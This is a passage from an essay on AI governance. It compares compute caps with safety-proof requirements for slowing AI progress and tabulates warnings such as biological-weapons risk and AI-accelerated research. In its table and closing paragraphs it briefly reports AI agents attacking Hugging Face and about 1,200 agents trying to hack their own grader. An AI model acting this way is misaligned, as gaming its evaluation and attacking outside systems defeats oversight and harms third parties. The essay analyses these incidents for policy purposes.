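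Comparing a slowdown to a slower car that still goes over the edge is fair if developers learn nothing from the extra time. Slowing down helps if it gives them time to identify the danger, as Amodei expects research on current models to do. His case therefore depends on how much researchers can learn in a few months, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that they have a lot to learn.

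### Limits on research or proof of safety

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he considers an international agreement necessary. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

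Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how to slow development. Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about which models to block. He still thinks the government should have the power to block a model, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

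In Cotra's simple model, if AI makes researchers ten times as productive and a cap cuts their computing power for experiments to a tenth of its former level, new methods arrive at the old pace. With a cap at a quarter of the former level, they would arrive about 1.6 times as fast as before. If productivity then rose to forty times its original level, the pace under the same cap would double to 3.2 times the old pace, so regulators would have to keep tightening the cap.

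A cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe, but regulators would have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research and from serving customers. It would slow harmless and dangerous progress alike, and it includes no criterion for when to lift it. A requirement to show safety does set a condition for continuing, but it is useful only if the evidence is reliable. As long as METR doubts that the leading developers could detect a rise in risk, there is a strong case for starting with a cap and moving to safety requirements once the tests improve.

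### Which warnings led to a slowdown

By late 2026, developers had received several warnings, some of which their policies had anticipated.

| Warning | Had a company named it in advance? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A model might help make biological weapons (2025) | Yes | Stronger safeguards, and the release went ahead |
| AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress (2026) | Yes, but Anthropic redefined the threshold in July | A dispute about whether Anthropic had crossed it, and part of Amodei's case for slowing down |
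| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (2026) | Not as a trigger for slowing down | The other part of Amodei's case, and support from rival companies |
| Anthropic judges its security and alignment too weak for its next model (2026) | No fixed test | A delay of at least six weeks |

Of these warnings, only the one about biological weapons worked as a trigger in the strict sense, and it led to better safeguards rather than a slowdown. The threshold for AI research covered the right danger, but by the time the evidence arrived, Anthropic was no longer bound to stop, and neither the company nor METR could say for certain that its models had crossed the threshold. Amodei then acted on the acceleration before that was clear.

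One can read this as a defence of judgement over fixed rules, because nobody writing a policy in 2023 would have listed 1,200 agents trying to hack their own grader, and Anthropic did slow down a little without a rule forcing it to. But the people who decided how much to slow down would lose money and position by doing so. Under version 3, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and an outside trust must approve only if the case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway.

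Anthropic's remaining promise to hold back unilaterally applies only when it is clearly ahead of everyone else. If leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic may never have a clear lead.
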